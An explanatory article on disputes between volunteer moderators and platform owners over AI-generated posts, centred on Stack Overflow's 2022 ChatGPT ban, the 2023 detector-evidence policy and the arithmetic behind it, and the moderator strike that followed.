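# Conflicts between volunteer moderators and platforms over AI-generated content, 2022 to 2026

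## Who moderates, who owns the site, and what each side can do

Volunteer moderators are unpaid users who can remove posts or block other users on a website they don't own. They do much of the reviewing on Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer technical questions, and on the discussion site Reddit. On Wikipedia, editors and elected administrators share this work. A site's host is the organisation that owns and runs it. The host pays for the servers, employs the engineers and sets the outer limits of what anyone may do on the site. Companies own Stack Overflow and Reddit, while a charity, the Wikimedia Foundation, hosts Wikipedia.

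Volunteers and hosts had quarrelled long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that writes text in reply to a prompt, and it let anyone produce a plausible answer or encyclopedia entry in seconds. Since then, volunteers and hosts have fought over who decides whether AI-generated content may appear on a site and what counts as proof that a model wrote it. They have also fought over money, because the archives that volunteers built turned out to be valuable to AI developers. Each side entered these disputes with existing powers, which differ a good deal from site to site.

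### Three arrangements

Stack Exchange, Inc. runs Stack Overflow and a network of similar sites on other subjects. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025), in *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, count 173 of them, each with its own rules. Users earn reputation points through other users' votes on their posts. These points unlock tools, from flagging a bad post (15 points) to closing or deleting one jointly with other experienced users. Users also elect a small number of moderators for life, whom Stack Exchange's *Who are the site moderators, and what is their role here?* calls "human exception handlers". A moderator's single vote closes a question immediately, and moderators can also lock posts, suspend users and delete accounts.

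Every moderator accepts Stack Exchange's *Moderator Agreement*, which defines a moderator as an independent volunteer, not an employee or agent, who must follow the company's policies and the instructions of its community staff. The company lists those policies separately, in Stack Exchange's *Mod agreement policies*, so that it can amend them without asking every moderator to accept a new agreement. If it finds a breach, it can end a moderator's privileges without warning, but it must give the reason in writing and allow an appeal. Stack Overflow's *A theory of moderation* (2009) also mentions a procedure that lets a site's moderators remove a colleague who will not cooperate.

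Reddit consists of subreddits, communities that each have a subject and a set of moderators. Each subreddit sets and enforces its own rules on top of the company's site-wide policy (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2025, *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*). Existing moderators or company staff appoint new moderators without a vote by members, and the company can remove them. The company also treats a subreddit as "abandoned" once its moderators have been away for a certain time, and other users can then ask to take over (Frey and Schneider, 2020, *Effective Voice*). This process is normally routine maintenance, but in a dispute it gives the company a ready-made way to replace moderators who have stopped working.

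Wikipedia's editors write the content rules themselves. When they disagree about a rule, they can open a request for comment (RfC), a public discussion that ends with an uninvolved editor judging the consensus. Administrators, whom the editors choose, can delete pages and block accounts. According to research that Frey and Schneider cite, community norms restrain administrators more than the software does. On the English-language edition, an elected committee of editors can also remove an administrator's powers. The Foundation mostly stays out of content decisions unless the law or its terms of use require it to act. But it runs the software, so it has a large say in what readers see around and above the articles.

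| | Stack Exchange | Reddit | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes content rules | Each site's users and moderators, within network-wide company policy | Each subreddit's moderators, within site-wide company policy | Editors, by consensus |
| Who can overrule them | The company, after a review period for moderators | The company | Editors in a new discussion; the Foundation on legal grounds or under its terms of use |
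| Who can remove a moderator | The company; fellow moderators through a set procedure | The company; other moderators of the subreddit | An elected committee (English edition); the Foundation in rare cases |
| Who earns money | The company, from business software, data licensing and advertising | The company, from advertising and data licensing | No owner takes a profit; the Foundation lives mainly on donations |

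### What hosts and volunteers get from each other

A platform could hire reviewers, but it would need a great many, and they would have to know whether an answer about a compiler or a medieval tax is correct. Volunteers have that knowledge and work unpaid. Stack Exchange wrote in Stack Overflow's *Our theory of moderation re visited* (2018) that letting communities elect leaders "with a lot of agency and little oversight" was terrifying, but it credited much of its success to trusting them. It had more than 600 moderators at the time. There is no settled estimate of what such work is worth, though Li and colleagues valued Reddit's at no less than $3.4 million for 2020, according to Wu and colleagues.

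Hosts can also sell reviewed text. Stack Overflow advertises a data-licensing product beside its blog post *A look back before we look forward* (2026), describing it as "decades of verified, technical knowledge" for improving AI, though volunteers did most of the verifying. Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, speaks of loyal users in similar terms, saying that the company has barely begun to bank "over a decade of karma", the points that users collect for popular posts (Pringle, *Reddit's share price has taken a battering this year*, 2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which has no shareholders, also offers a commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia's text in a form suited to AI developers.

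The benefits to volunteers are harder to list. Stack Exchange makes a yearly donation to charity in its moderators' honour, but that hardly explains why they volunteer. The people Wu and colleagues interviewed talked about building a reference that strangers would find through a search engine years later, getting credit for it, and having a say in how the site was run. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) is by a researcher who also moderates AskHistorians, a subreddit where experts answer questions about history. Gilbert calls the work "stressful, unsupported, and profoundly un-fun" and says that people do it because online communities matter to them.

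If moderators volunteer mostly for recognition and influence, a platform that makes decisions without consulting them reduces what they get from the work. This helps to explain why disputes about procedure become so heated on these sites. Stack Exchange contributors told Wu and colleagues that they saw themselves as stakeholders, and many dated their loss of trust to 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator, Monica Cellio.

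### Exit, voice and loyalty

Most writing on such conflicts uses terms from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman argued that when a firm or organisation gets worse, people can stop buying or resign, which he called exit, or complain to management or another authority, which he called voice. Loyalty leads people to put off leaving and speak up instead. Hirschman added that members who have influence, or think they have, tend to grow attached, so a platform that listens to its members should see fewer of them leave.

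Leaving a subreddit is easier than leaving Reddit. It takes one click, and a person who leaves in disgust usually stays on the site. Frey and Schneider observe that the departure may even sharpen the profile that the company offers to advertisers. Someone who leaves the whole site leaves behind the archive, the readers and most of their colleagues. Anyone may copy Stack Exchange's posts under their open licence, and a group of volunteers can use them to set up a rival site, but they can't copy the site's readers and contributors.

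Wu and colleagues propose "credible exit" as the remedy. If contributors can carry on their work elsewhere, the host has reason to take their complaints seriously. *Taking voice seriously*, a later reply to the literature on Hirschman, casts some doubt on this. It argues that leaders respond when members can leave easily and also when they cannot leave at all, since people with no way out have strong reason to organise. Leaders respond less when leaving is possible but hard. Volunteer moderators seem to be in roughly that position. A determined few can leave, and they are likely to be the ones who would have organised the rest. On this view, a half-built alternative could leave a community weaker than it would be with no alternative at all.

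Hirschman placed the boycott on the border between voice and exit because boycotting customers leave to change a policy and make it known that they would come back. Wu and colleagues describe strikes the same way. The description also fits moderators who stop clearing the queue of flagged posts while their representatives talk to the company.

### Voice that binds

Hirschman counted both a letter of complaint and a vote in an election as voice, but Frey and Schneider distinguish affective from effective voice. Affective voice, such as debate, tries to move or persuade whoever holds power. Effective voice, such as a vote, brings about a binding result through a transparent process. Frey and Schneider find plenty of affective voice online but very little effective voice. They also criticize the lack of elections for moderators, who on many sites can silence other users. To make voice effective,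 a community needs a rule or technical arrangement that obliges the host to act on its decisions.

Such a mechanism can exist formally but have no effect. In 2009 Facebook let its users vote on a change to its policies and promised to honour the result if 30 percent of active users, about 60 million people, took part. Only about 600,000 did. Frey and Schneider leave open whether the users were lazy, uninformed or unimpressed by both options.

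Stack Exchange and its moderators reworked their agreement between November 2019 and July 2020, when the company announced the new text (Stack Exchange, 2020). It published further promises as part of the settlement of a 2023 strike. The company must now show moderators any network-wide policy that concerns them at least seven business days before it takes effect. With narrow exceptions, it may not order them to act against users unless a public policy justifies the order. Neither promise gives moderators a veto, so the review period is still what Frey and Schneider call affective voice.

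The agreement's stronger clause lets moderators rule on whether the company has broken it. The procedure that Stack Exchange set out runs as follows:

1. At least 15 moderators sign a petition that names the breach and the actions they want undone.
2. The company has seven business days to concede or to defend itself.
3. If it defends itself, moderators vote for ten business days. Employees have no vote.
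4. If at least 20 percent of active moderators vote, and at least 90 percent of those voting find a breach, the company must reverse the actions and publish an explanation and an apology.

With 500 active moderators, 100 votes would be enough for a valid result, but 11 dissenters among those 100 would block a finding against the company. One commenter on the proposal objected that the 90 percent threshold and the private discussion together favoured the company in all but the most flagrant cases. The vote also covers only breaches of the agreement, so moderators cannot use it against a policy they detest if the company has posted that policy for review as required.

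Commenters also disagreed about the legal force of the arrangement. One called it a binding contract. Shog9 had argued earlier, in a comment that survives in Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Questions about the new minimum age for diamond moderators*, that it was closer to the licence terms people accept to use software. On that reading, a moderator accepts conditions in return for access, and the important thing is how the company's conduct looks to everyone else. This seems the better guide to practice. The company can amend the agreement on sixty days' notice, and a volunteer with no wages at stake is unlikely to sue. The company's main reason to keep its word is that breaking it would be embarrassing in front of people whose work it needs. Wu and colleagues would go further and give a community representative a seat on the board, with a veto over network-wide moderation policy.

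On Wikipedia, a request for comment (RfC) already works as effective voice on content, because editors and administrators enforce the outcome. It does not have comparable power over the Wikimedia Foundation's engineers. Frey and Schneider guess that nonprofit ownership makes a host more willing to treat users somewhat like citizens.

### Striking without a wage

When employees strike, they lose wages and their employer loses output. Both sides have a contract to return to, and in many countries labour law governs what each may do in the meantime. Volunteer moderators who stop work lose no income and break no employment contract, and Stack Exchange's agreement lets moderators resign for any reason without penalty. Moderators can therefore start a strike easily, and they are not forced to end it by lost wages.

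Striking moderators don't owe the host their labour, but they also have no right to their positions, so the host can replace them if it can find other volunteers. Finding them is difficult because a replacement must know the subject, learn the local rules and be willing to work unpaid during a dispute. The harm a stoppage does also depends on the site. A moderator told Wu and colleagues that a small site could manage for five days without moderators, but that the queues on Stack Overflow would fill immediately.

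Loyalty makes striking more awkward, because spam and bad answers pile up on the site that the strikers spent years tidying, and readers suffer before the owners do. Nothing pulls unpaid strikers back, either. Some will find other things to do, and a protest meant as voice turns into exit without anyone having decided on it. Moderators can also resist more quietly by enforcing an unwelcome policy slowly or hardly at all. Frey and Schneider draw on the legal scholar Heather Gerken's account of junior officials who drag their feet in this way over orders they dislike.

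### Why fluent text is harder to review than spam

Ordinary spam usually contains links, repeats itself or is unrelated to the question, so a filter or a quick glance will catch most of it. An LLM's answer is usually grammatical, confident and on topic, so only someone who knows the field or looks the matter up will find any errors in its substance. Checking an answer may take an hour, though posting it takes seconds. Gilbert explains that Reddit's ranking makes this worse because it favors early posts, so a generated answer collects votes while the expert is still writing.

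Moderators who want to keep out AI-generated text must also judge whether a person or an LLM wrote a post. The fifteen Reddit moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed in 2023 looked for signs in the writing and in the account's behaviour, a method they knew was slow and fallible. AI detectors, which estimate how likely it is that an LLM wrote a text, were too unreliable to replace the moderators' judgement, and earlier research had found some of them biased against people writing in a second language. Models have improved since, and Gilbert wrote in September 2026 that telling humans from machines was getting harder. Mistaking a person's writing for an LLM's does more damage than misclassifying an advertisement, because it accuses a real person of cheating. AskHistorians allows appeals, but its moderators have banned people they mistook for bots, and Gilbert has seen some of the wrongly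 accused withdraw from the community.

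## Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers and the dispute over detecting them, December 2022 to June 2023

Stack Overflow's moderators banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, within days of the chatbot's release, mainly because the answers took too much work to review. Thousands had arrived, and reviewers often needed subject knowledge and a close reading to tell that an answer was wrong. The moderators wrote that this had "effectively swamped our volunteer-based quality curation infrastructure", according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*. They also thought ChatGPT was right too rarely for its answers to be useful, as Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* reported. They called the ban temporary and expected to work out a final policy with staff and users.

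Under the ban, moderators could sanction someone for posting a ChatGPT answer even if the answer was otherwise acceptable. They no longer had to check each answer's substance, but they had to establish that ChatGPT had written it.

The company backed the ban. In a Help Center article, later quoted by a user on Stack Exchange, it explained that GPT (the family of models behind ChatGPT) wrote well enough that voters, who normally sort good answers from bad, often missed severe errors. It let moderators suspend anyone who pasted in such text for up to 30 days, "with or without prior notice or warning", and suspension for a first offence became normal as a result. The company also raised the wait between new users' first posts from three minutes to 30. Other sites on the network wrote their own rules. Journeyman Geek, who had been a moderator for almost ten years, recalled in a reply to Stack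 Exchange (2023) that the result was a patchwork, with suspensions of up to a year, and that moderators had raised the problem publicly but heard nothing from the company until the following May.

### The private instruction of 29 May 2023

The company reversed its position on 29 May 2023. On the private forum it shares with moderators, it asked them to stop using AI detectors to support claims that a post was AI-generated, and to stop suspending people for AI-generated content in general. It also withdrew the permission for 30-day suspensions, on Stack Overflow and on any other site that had informally adopted it.

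Staff had run detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, so they could count every positive result as a mistake. The detectors misclassified 32 percent of these posts, plus or minus 6 points. A moderator who acted on a positive result from either of two detectors would wrongly accuse the writers of about half the human posts. Requiring both detectors to agree reduced the error to 12 percent, plus or minus 7 points, which the company still considered too high. The three figures are consistent, since 32 plus 32, minus the 12 that both detectors got wrong, is 52. But the company also wrote that half of the posts *flagged* by either detector could be human, which is a different quantity because it depends on how many answers are AI-generated.

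The company was more alarmed about bias. It cited research in which detectors misclassified roughly 45 to 80 percent of the work of non-native English writers. Staff had no record of users' native languages, so they looked for the same bias by country. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for GPT use as their share of participation would predict. The ratio was 2.7 for Bangladesh, 1.75 for India and 0.6 for the United States, and it was similarly low for Sweden, Great Britain and Australia. The company did not share the underlying data. It said it did not think moderators were consciously biased and blamed their tools.

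It then allowed moderators to accept only an author's own admission, freely given, as proof that a post was AI-generated. Moderators could not ask for an admission, and a general admission of using GPT might not count unless it covered the post in question. Obvious leftovers from pasting, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, counted as an admission. Suspicious timing could only prompt a moderator to look at the quality of a user's answers. Similar structure across those answers was not enough either, because detectors might be reacting to patterns that second-language writers rely on. Moderators also had to reject user reports based on a detector or on intuition. The company distrusted intuition because it believed that users had learned what GPT sounds like from the detectors' results.

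The only way moderators could still deal with a suspicious account was to suspend it for repeatedly posting poor answers, provided that they did not "make it about GPT". But judging an answer poor requires a close reading by an expert, which moderators had been unable to provide for thousands of answers in December. The company conceded that enforcement was now "in pretty rough shape".

### A milder version for the public

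A day later the company published a shorter public version, which differed from the private one on most of the points moderators cared about.

| | Private instruction, 29 May | Public version, 30 May |
|---|---|---|
| Suspensions for AI content | Moderators should stop issuing them | Moderators should apply "a very strict standard of evidence" |
| Acceptable evidence | A free admission, including obvious leftovers from pasting | No positive definition; guesses from style and behaviour do not count |
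| Detector errors | 32 percent of older human posts | An unacceptably high rate, with no figure |
| Bias | Suspension ratios for named countries | A suspicion of bias for or against residents of "specific countries" |

Users who read both texts disagreed about how much they differed. On Server Fault, the network's site for system administrators, *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts* treated the two as having basically the same effect, since moderators could no longer act on a post just because it seemed AI-generated. The company did concede in the public version that its standard would have ruled out most of the suspensions issued until then. But readers of that version could not have guessed that the standard amounted to requiring a user to confess without being asked. To them, moderators who objected must have looked as though they were resisting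 a request to be careful, and in several replies to Stack Exchange, users accused the company of creating this impression deliberately.

The company kept the full text private because published enforcement rules can help people evade them. One commenter welcomed the secrecy, thinking that publication would have let anyone gaming the system get away with it. Another pointed out that generated answers were already arriving in large numbers and that the people posting them paid no attention to the policy's limits. The company published the private text on 26 July 2023, after replacing the policy.

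### The company's argument from its data

A number of moderators soon declared a strike over the new policy, as DevClass reported. Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice president of community, defended the policy in a statement to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), saying that detector use had gone together with a "dramatic upswing" in suspensions of people with little or no earlier content on the site. The fuller case came on 7 June 2023 from Philippe, in *GPT on the platform* (2023), whose subtitle is *Data, actions, and outcomes*. It concerns Stack Overflow's frequent answerers, meaning people who post three or more answers in a given week, and runs as follows:

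1. Before moderators could suspend people for GPT use, they suspended about 0.4 percent of each week's frequent answerers within three weeks. Afterwards they suspended 6.6 percent, about sixteen times as many.
2. If all of those people had been posting AI answers, and each had posted exactly three, Stack Overflow would have received at least 330 AI answers a week.
3. The company's own measure showed only 70 to 100 a week.
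4. Many of the suspended people had therefore not used AI.

The 330 answers correspond to 110 suspended people a week, or 6.6 percent of about 1,700 frequent answerers. That total is roughly in line with the count of one user who replied to the post and found 1,360 frequent answerers in a single week of April 2023.

The third step uses the drafts that Stack Exchange's software saves a few seconds after a writer stops typing. A person who composes an answer on the site usually leaves several saved drafts, while someone who pastes in a finished text from ChatGPT leaves few or none. Many honest users also leave few drafts, often because they write in a separate document, so the company could not use the measure to judge any one answer. Instead it tracked the ratio between answers with many saved drafts and answers with few. A shift towards few drafts after ChatGPT's release suggested that people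 were pasting in answers, and the size of the shift gave a rough estimate of how many, though random variation could push that estimate below zero.

On this measure, AI answers settled at about 700 a week in early 2023, or 2.5 percent of all answers, and then fell steeply in both number and share. The suspension rate did not change. sysadmin1138, a Server Fault moderator who saw the data before the public did, found it compelling and wrote that pasting had returned to its earlier level by about the start of May.

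Philippe's first supporting argument was that suspensions seemed capable of explaining the pace at which the number of frequent answerers was falling, which had reached a 42 percent decline since ChatGPT's release. About 32 percent of one week's frequent answerers had also been frequent answerers at some point in the previous eight weeks. If suspensions removed 7 percent of people regardless of whether they used AI, the group should shrink by about 2.2 percent a week (7 percent of 32 percent), close to the observed 2.4 percent. This calculation assumes that suspensions fell on established users as often as on newcomers, which was part of the dispute. His second argument concerned appeals, where staff said they could nearly always verify a moderator's reasons for a suspension but could not in many GPT cases.

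Philippe acknowledged that the staff who did the work were "engineers and community managers, not scientists", and could not rule out that only a few suspensions were wrong. But he argued that no healthy community can remove 7 percent of its active participants every week, even if every suspension is accurate. Moderators who wanted AI answers gone did not accept that losing the people who posted them harmed the site.

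### How many flagged answers would be innocent

The staff post also describes a second, larger test, in which staff ran a detector hosted on HuggingFace on 500 answers written before ChatGPT, each at least 400 characters long. The detector scores each text from 0 to 1. With a cutoff of 0.50, it misclassified about 18 percent of these human answers as AI-generated. The error rate fell to about 8 percent at 0.90 and 5 percent at 0.97. The company wanted a rate below 2 percent before it would discuss using a detector, and the tool achieved that only at 0.9975. Two percent of 500 is ten answers, so that last result rests on very few cases.

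An error rate of 18 percent sounds as if 82 percent of flagged answers would really be AI-generated. The true share can be far lower, because it also depends on how common AI answers are. If *p* is the share of answers that are AI-generated, *f* the false positive rate and *d* the share of AI answers that the detector catches, then:

innocent share of flagged answers = (1 − *p*)*f* ÷ [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pd*]

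If 2.5 percent of answers were AI-generated, as the company estimated for early 2023, then 10,000 answers would include 250 AI answers and 9,750 human ones. The company gave no detection rate, but a detector that caught 90 percent of AI answers and wrongly flagged 18 percent of human ones would flag 225 AI answers and 1,755 human ones. About 89 percent of the flagged answers would be written by humans. If the detector caught every AI answer, that share would still be about 88 percent.

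| AI share of the answers checked | False positive rate | AI answers flagged | Human answers flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 18% | 225 | 1,755 | 89% |
| 2.5% | 2% | 225 | 195 | 46% |
| 50% | 18% | 4,500 | 900 | 17% |
| 50% | 2% | 4,500 | 100 | 2% |

The company could have made a stronger case against scanning the whole site, since even a detector that met its 1-in-50 standard would then be wrong about nearly half of the answers it flagged. But the lower rows of the table are closer to what moderators described doing. If they checked only answers that already looked suspicious, and half of those were AI-generated, the poor detector would be wrong about one flagged answer in six, and a detector that met the standard about one in fifty.

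Philippe also used "false positive rate" in two senses. In the HuggingFace test, it is the share of human answers that the detector flags. Elsewhere in the post, he wrote that a 1-in-50 rate would still have meant around 150 wrongful suspensions on Stack Overflow in six months. There it can only mean the share of suspensions that were wrong, because 2 percent of all human answers over six months would be many thousands. (The figure implies about 7,500 suspensions in total, a number the company declined to publish.) The detector's failure to meet the standard in the first sense is therefore weak evidence that moderators failed to meet it in the second.

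### What moderators used as evidence

The moderators mainly replied that the company had tested the wrong thing. Many of them had never used a detector, and those who had mostly ignored scores below 90 percent, whereas the company's headline figure of 32 percent used a cutoff of 50 percent. One Stack Overflow moderator who had handled more than 10,000 reports of GPT answers said that detectors had played no part in the work. But Journeyman Geek acknowledged that users often ran a post through a detector to confirm a hunch before reporting it.

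Moderators said they looked at writing style, posting speed and the user's history. One user who replied to the post on Stack Exchange described reporting an account that had been silent for six years and then posted ten answers in half an hour, all in ChatGPT's style. Another account had always posted code with only a few words, then suddenly posted four polished answers in an hour. Some answers called functions that appeared nowhere else on the internet. These signs don't prove that a machine wrote a text, but they raise the probability that one did before anyone runs a detector, which moves the case from the upper half of the table to the lower.

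A moderator can also learn more from several posts by one person than from a single post. One commenter suggested testing the detector on three answers at a time, expecting far fewer mistakes. A detector that was wrong about 1 human answer in 13 would be wrong about all three only once in roughly 2,200 cases if its errors were independent, but they probably are not. The company had privately warned moderators that a detector that misreads one of a person's answers may well misread the others, and someone writing in a second language has the same habits in every post.

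The company held that people could not tell GPT answers from human ones accurately enough to moderate the site. Philippe called this an "evidence-backed assumption", but the evidence offered was indirect. Moderators had volunteered for a blind test, and one user proposed taking 100 questions from before 2020, adding a ChatGPT answer to 50 of them, and asking two experienced moderators to find the added answers. Another user wrote that the company had declined to test the moderators. The company said it could not list wrongful suspensions because that would require a reliable detection method, which nobody had.

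The appeals were also inconclusive. A Stack Overflow moderator could find only three GPT appeals that staff had passed on to the site's moderators. In one, the user admitted using ChatGPT, and in another, a staff member was satisfied that the user had done so. In the third, staff agreed only that the user had probably not written each answer specifically for the question it was posted under. A commenter said staff could not verify about two dozen appeals. Staff apparently did not ask the moderators involved about most of these, which may be why many went unverified.

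Researchers have since run something like the test that the moderators wanted. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, hired people to sort 300 non-fiction articles into human-written and AI-generated. People who rarely used tools like ChatGPT did little better than chance. But the majority vote of five frequent users was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, and it beat most of the automatic detectors in the study even when the researchers had disguised the AI text. The frequent users noticed words that AI models use often, and qualities such as formality and a lack of originality.

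The study supports the moderators on the central question, because it shows that people can learn to recognise AI text through experience with it. It does not show that every suspension was right. Stack Overflow answers are much shorter than articles and may be mostly code, and a moderator usually decides alone rather than voting with four colleagues. The models in the study are also old now, and in September 2026 Gilbert had the impression that detection was getting harder. Wikipedia's editors warn one another against relying on style alone. In the strike settlement, Stack Exchange accepted an agreed list of strong and weak signs as grounds for action, and so gave up its claim that only a confession was sufficient.

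The company was right that the detectors of 2023 were unfit for checking a whole site, but that is not true of every newer tool. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one on texts of many kinds and lengths. The commercial tools did better, and one, Pangram, kept false positives to no more than 1 in 200 without missing much AI text. This limit is four times stricter than the standard set by the company, which had promised to reconsider if a detector of this quality appeared. But if 2.5 percent of answers were AI-generated and the detector caught nine in ten of them, a false positive rate of 1 in 200 would still mean that people had written about 18 percent of the flagged answers, so someone would still have to look at the user's history.

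### Countries and second-language writers

The private instruction cites no source for its warning about non-native writers, but the figures closely match those in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023). Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors classified nearly all the American essays correctly, but on average they labelled about 61 percent of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. About a fifth of the TOEFL essays were mislabelled by all seven detectors.

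Many of these detectors measured how predictable each word was to a language model, on the theory that a model writes predictable text. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and more common phrases, so their text is also predictable and can be mistaken for a model's. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them as AI-generated.

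The company was right to take this seriously in 2023, but its country figures do not show that the same thing had happened on Stack Overflow. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times the expected number of suspensions, which could be because detectors misread their English or because more of them were posting ChatGPT answers. Users who replied to the instruction mentioned reasons to expect the second explanation. In Stack Overflow's 2023 survey of developers, 83.6 percent of respondents in India used AI tools or planned to, and 55.2 percent trusted their accuracy, both the highest shares of any country. Some commenters believed that a high reputation score on the site helps people find work in certain countries, which would give users there a reason to produce answers in bulk. This evidence only suggests a motive, and respondents who used AI tools or planned to did not necessarily paste the output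 into Stack Overflow.

The company could have tested whether the detectors were biased by running them on posts from before ChatGPT, since it treated all the answers in that part of its sample as human-written and knew which countries they came from. Flagging old Pakistani posts much more often than old American ones would have shown bias, while any other result would have made a difference in users' behaviour the more likely cause. The company reported no such comparison. Even a biased detector would have mattered only as far as it influenced suspensions, and one user who reported posts recalled spotting suspicious text by its perfect grammar before looking at the author's name.

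A commenter pointed out that some second-language writers were also using ChatGPT to improve their English. Their answers combined their own ideas with AI wording. A detector that flagged such an answer would be right that it contained AI text. But the moderators had objected in December to answers that nobody had checked, and these writers may have checked theirs carefully. Measuring a detector's accuracy therefore can't settle whether the ban should cover them.

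### Whether the draft measure missed AI answers

If moderators were mostly right, there must have been more AI answers than the draft measure showed. Users who replied to the staff post suggested how the measure could have missed them. It assumes that people who used AI in May behaved like those who had used it in December, but by May they had strong reasons to behave differently, because moderators were suspending people whose answers looked pasted. Changing a few words, removing the chatbot's stock opening or marking up the code takes time in the answer box, and the software saves a draft at every pause. The 30-minute wait between answers gave new users plenty of time for these edits. One user pasted a ChatGPT answer and formatted it decently in three drafts. Another cited a browser extension that supposedly typed answers at human speed, but a commenter noticed that its demonstration video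 did not show it typing in the answer box.

Users also reported seeing far more AI answers than the 10 to 15 a day that the company estimated for the whole site. On the day the post appeared, one commenter found an account that had posted 14 obvious ChatGPT answers in the previous hour. Another user reported seeing more than 100 that week without looking hard. These counts depend on the same human judgement that the company doubted, and some come from the first days after moderators stopped enforcing the ban, when people may have posted more freely. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the company's estimate.

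kaya3, a user who answered the staff post point by point, attacked the reasoning that links suspensions to errors. Philippe had argued that if nearly all the suspensions were correct, large numbers of regular users must have suddenly turned to ChatGPT and gone on doing so for months. kaya3 replied that a steady stream of new accounts would produce the same figures, as would people who came back after a suspension and did it again. This fits the company's own statement to IT Brew that the suspended users had little or no earlier content. A "frequent answerer" in the company's data needed only three answers in one week, so an account created on Monday could qualify by Tuesday. Moderators also suspended people for spam and copied text, and some of those cases would have ended up in the 6.6 percent.

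kaya3 also made a weaker objection, that the draft measure should give AI answers as a share of all answers rather than a count, because the total was falling too. Philippe had said that the share was falling as well, and comparing 330 answers a week with 100 requires counts anyway.

The company had checked the draft measure against others only at the early peak, before people had much reason to disguise their answers, so the measure is decent evidence for the surge in December 2022 but rather poor evidence for the low numbers in May 2023. The gap between 330 and 100 could come from wrongful suspensions, disguised answers or both. Later research on detection cannot show which, because it cannot establish who wrote those answers. Studies of experienced readers make it less likely that wrongful suspensions account for most of the gap.

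### Whether suspensions drove answerers away

The company feared that Stack Overflow was losing the people who answer its questions. Philippe rejected the explanation that the 30-minute wait between new users' first posts had caused the loss. He argued that the wait should have caused one sudden drop and then a return to the earlier, slower decline, but this pattern did not appear in the data. One user asked in reply why the wait's effect could not have built up over time. Philippe also rejected a shortage of questions as the cause, because the number of questions per frequent answerer had risen to about 18 a week.

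kaya3 showed with a small example why this does not follow. Imagine a site with 100 questions a day, 50 people who answer one each and 10 enthusiasts who answer five each. Questions then fall to 60 a day, and the enthusiasts, who notice the shortage most, leave at a higher rate. Five of them remain, along with 35 of the others, and between them they still answer all 60 questions. There are now 12 questions for every enthusiast, up from 10, although a shortage of questions caused the whole decline.

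Another user tested the idea on real data, comparing a week in November 2022 with a week in April 2023. Answers had fallen from 33,571 to 21,001, and frequent answerers from 2,399 to 1,360. The user randomly removed answers from the November data until the total matched April's, and repeated this 1,000 times. An average of 1,461 frequent answerers remained. A general fall in answering would therefore account for about 940 of the 1,039 lost frequent answerers, because many people who used to post three answers now posted one or two and fell below the company's threshold. The number of people posting more than 20 answers a week fell no further than the simulation predicted.

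That leaves a shortfall of about 100 people, close to the number of frequent answerers that moderators were suspending each week. Suspensions, the 30-minute wait, or both may have contributed to it. Two weeks of data are not enough to separate their effects, but they suggest that the company was blaming moderators for a decline that happened mostly because people took their questions to ChatGPT.

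Later evidence supports the company more on the question of newcomers. *Unraveling the Impact*, a journal study of the ban's effects, suggests that fewer people made their first contribution to Stack Overflow after the ban. Some of the missing newcomers would have come only to paste in ChatGPT answers, which moderators did not want. Others may have been suspended after their first few posts and never returned, as the company feared. Stack Overflow's later policy, *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, keeps the ban on AI-generated answers but now allows moderators to start with a warning, and it mentions suspension only as a possibility for repeated infractions.

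## The Stack Exchange strike and its settlement, June to August 2023

Stack Exchange, Inc.'s instruction on AI-generated answers set off the moderators' strike in June 2023, but their complaints against the company went back years. Many strikers traced the dispute to the case of Monica Cellio in 2019.

### The Cellio affair and the years after it

On 27 September 2019 the company removed Cellio from her moderator positions without warning and for reasons that remained unclear. Four days later an employee was emailing a reporter from The Register, a technology news site, and claiming that Cellio had broken the code of conduct. These dates come from *Why I’m signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* (2023), a blog post by someone who had already left the network but still signed the letter.

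Several moderators resigned in protest. George Stocker, a long-serving Stack Overflow moderator, left around the same time and complained that the company decided on its own whom to review and remove. Dice (2019) quoted his view that the company had "forgotten how to lead, how to persuade, and how to talk with the community". He thought the decline had begun by 2014.

The company rewrote its agreement with moderators after the affair, but other quarrels followed. Wu and colleagues' interviewees recalled a proposal from the company's user-experience researchers to let users vote without first earning reputation points. The interviewees suspected that some of these researchers had never used the site. A former community manager, employed to mediate between the company and its users, said that volunteers had been stuck with the same tools for five years while the network outgrew them. The strikers,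 quoted in LowEndBox's *Going Down in Flames Like Reddit* (2023), similarly complained that the company had spent more than five years ignoring fixes that would take "two minutes".

The same community manager said the job became impossible when the company stopped talking publicly about its plans. The manager no longer knew which subjects were allowed, and "so I just stopped talking." A former employee, replying to Stack Exchange when it published the private AI instruction, recalled that in the company's early years staff could discuss nearly everything in public, and a founder read out the short list of exceptions on regular company-wide calls.

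Just before the strike, the company laid off 58 people (on 10 May 2023) and privately told moderators that it was about to make a major and irrevocable change to a basic system on every site. Neither side has said publicly what the change was. Moderators called it "the second shoe", and for a few days it worried some of them as much as the AI policy did.

### From a chat room to an open letter

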